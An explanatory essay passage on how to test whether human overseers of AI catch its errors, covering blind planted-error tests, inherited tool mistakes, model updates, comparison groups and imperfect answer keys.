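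Researchers have also used these cases to evaluate AI. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, biopsies showed where the cancers were, so the answer key did not depend on any AI. If the scheme also recorded which AI tools each reader had trained with, researchers could check whether readers were more likely to miss cancers that their own tools missed than cancers that other tools missed.

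Forensic laboratories have gone further in hiding tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory submits invented cases that look like real ones to sections handling drugs, firearms, fingerprints and other evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and that tests they know about may overstate their accuracy.

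Regulators have begun to recommend similar checks for people who oversee AI. The EDPS suggests occasionally testing operators without the system, and planting anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly they respond. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Neither recommends checking whether an operator's mistakes match the system's.

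### Errors that nobody has found

Testers who plant errors also affect how many get caught, because they choose how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. An employer could make its overseers look nearly twice as good at catching errors by planting larger ones.

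Real AI errors from the past avoid this problem, but a collection of them contains only the errors that somebody found. If reviewers found them by reading the AI's output, the collection will lack the errors that reviewers tend to miss, including any they inherited from the AI. Errors revealed by later events avoid this bias, though some errors never come to light.

### When the model changes during training

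A trainee may spend three years learning with a tool that its developer replaces every few months. By the time she takes the test, the current model may no longer make the mistakes she learned to recognize. EDPS warns that an update can make earlier training obsolete, and an update can also make a test obsolete.

Testers should keep the outputs of the models used in training, so that they can test the trainee on those models' errors to see which ones she inherited, and separately on the current model's errors to see whether she can supervise it now. If she inherited a mistake that the current model no longer makes, she will raise false alarms, but the mistake won't cause her to miss the current model's errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, which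 take much more time and expertise than a checklist. They suggest using a checklist first and an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

### Testing without an untouched group

Trainees who have never used AI are becoming hard to find, so researchers could instead compare people who trained with two different tools, A and B. Suppose the A group misses 35% of the errors that only A makes and 20% of those that only B makes, while the B group shows the reverse. If the researchers assigned the tools at random, this would be strong evidence that people learned their own tool's mistakes, even without a group that had never used AI. But the comparison can't show whether people learned the mistakes that both tools make, which are the ones a second AI would also miss.

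To test for shared mistakes, researchers could use old records. If radiologists read a set of scans before AI tools arrived, new trainees could read the same scans, and researchers could compare the two groups' errors. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the groups would differ in other ways, such as the equipment they were used to. Organisations that still have overseers who trained without AI could record those overseers' judgments now for later comparison.

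### When the right answer is uncertain

All of these tests require an answer key, which many tasks lack. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 collections of test questions and used eight. They required answer keys to be at least 90% correct. That was accurate enough to test models that got about a third of the questions wrong, but it would not be for a much better AI.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases and the answer key is right on 90%, with unrelated errors. They would disagree on 1,400 cases, and in 950 of those the AI would be right and the key wrong. An overseer who correctly accepted the AI's answers in those 950 cases would be marked as having missed errors. Even if the key were 99% right, about one in six of the AI's apparent errors would be mistakes in the key. The key has to be more accurate as the AI improves.

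Some judgments have no agreed answer even in principle. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once. Testers can still plant violations of a rule the organisation has already adopted. For example, they could include two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex but that the AI treats differently. This would show whether overseers notice breaches of that rule, but not whether they would notice unfairness that no rule covers yet.
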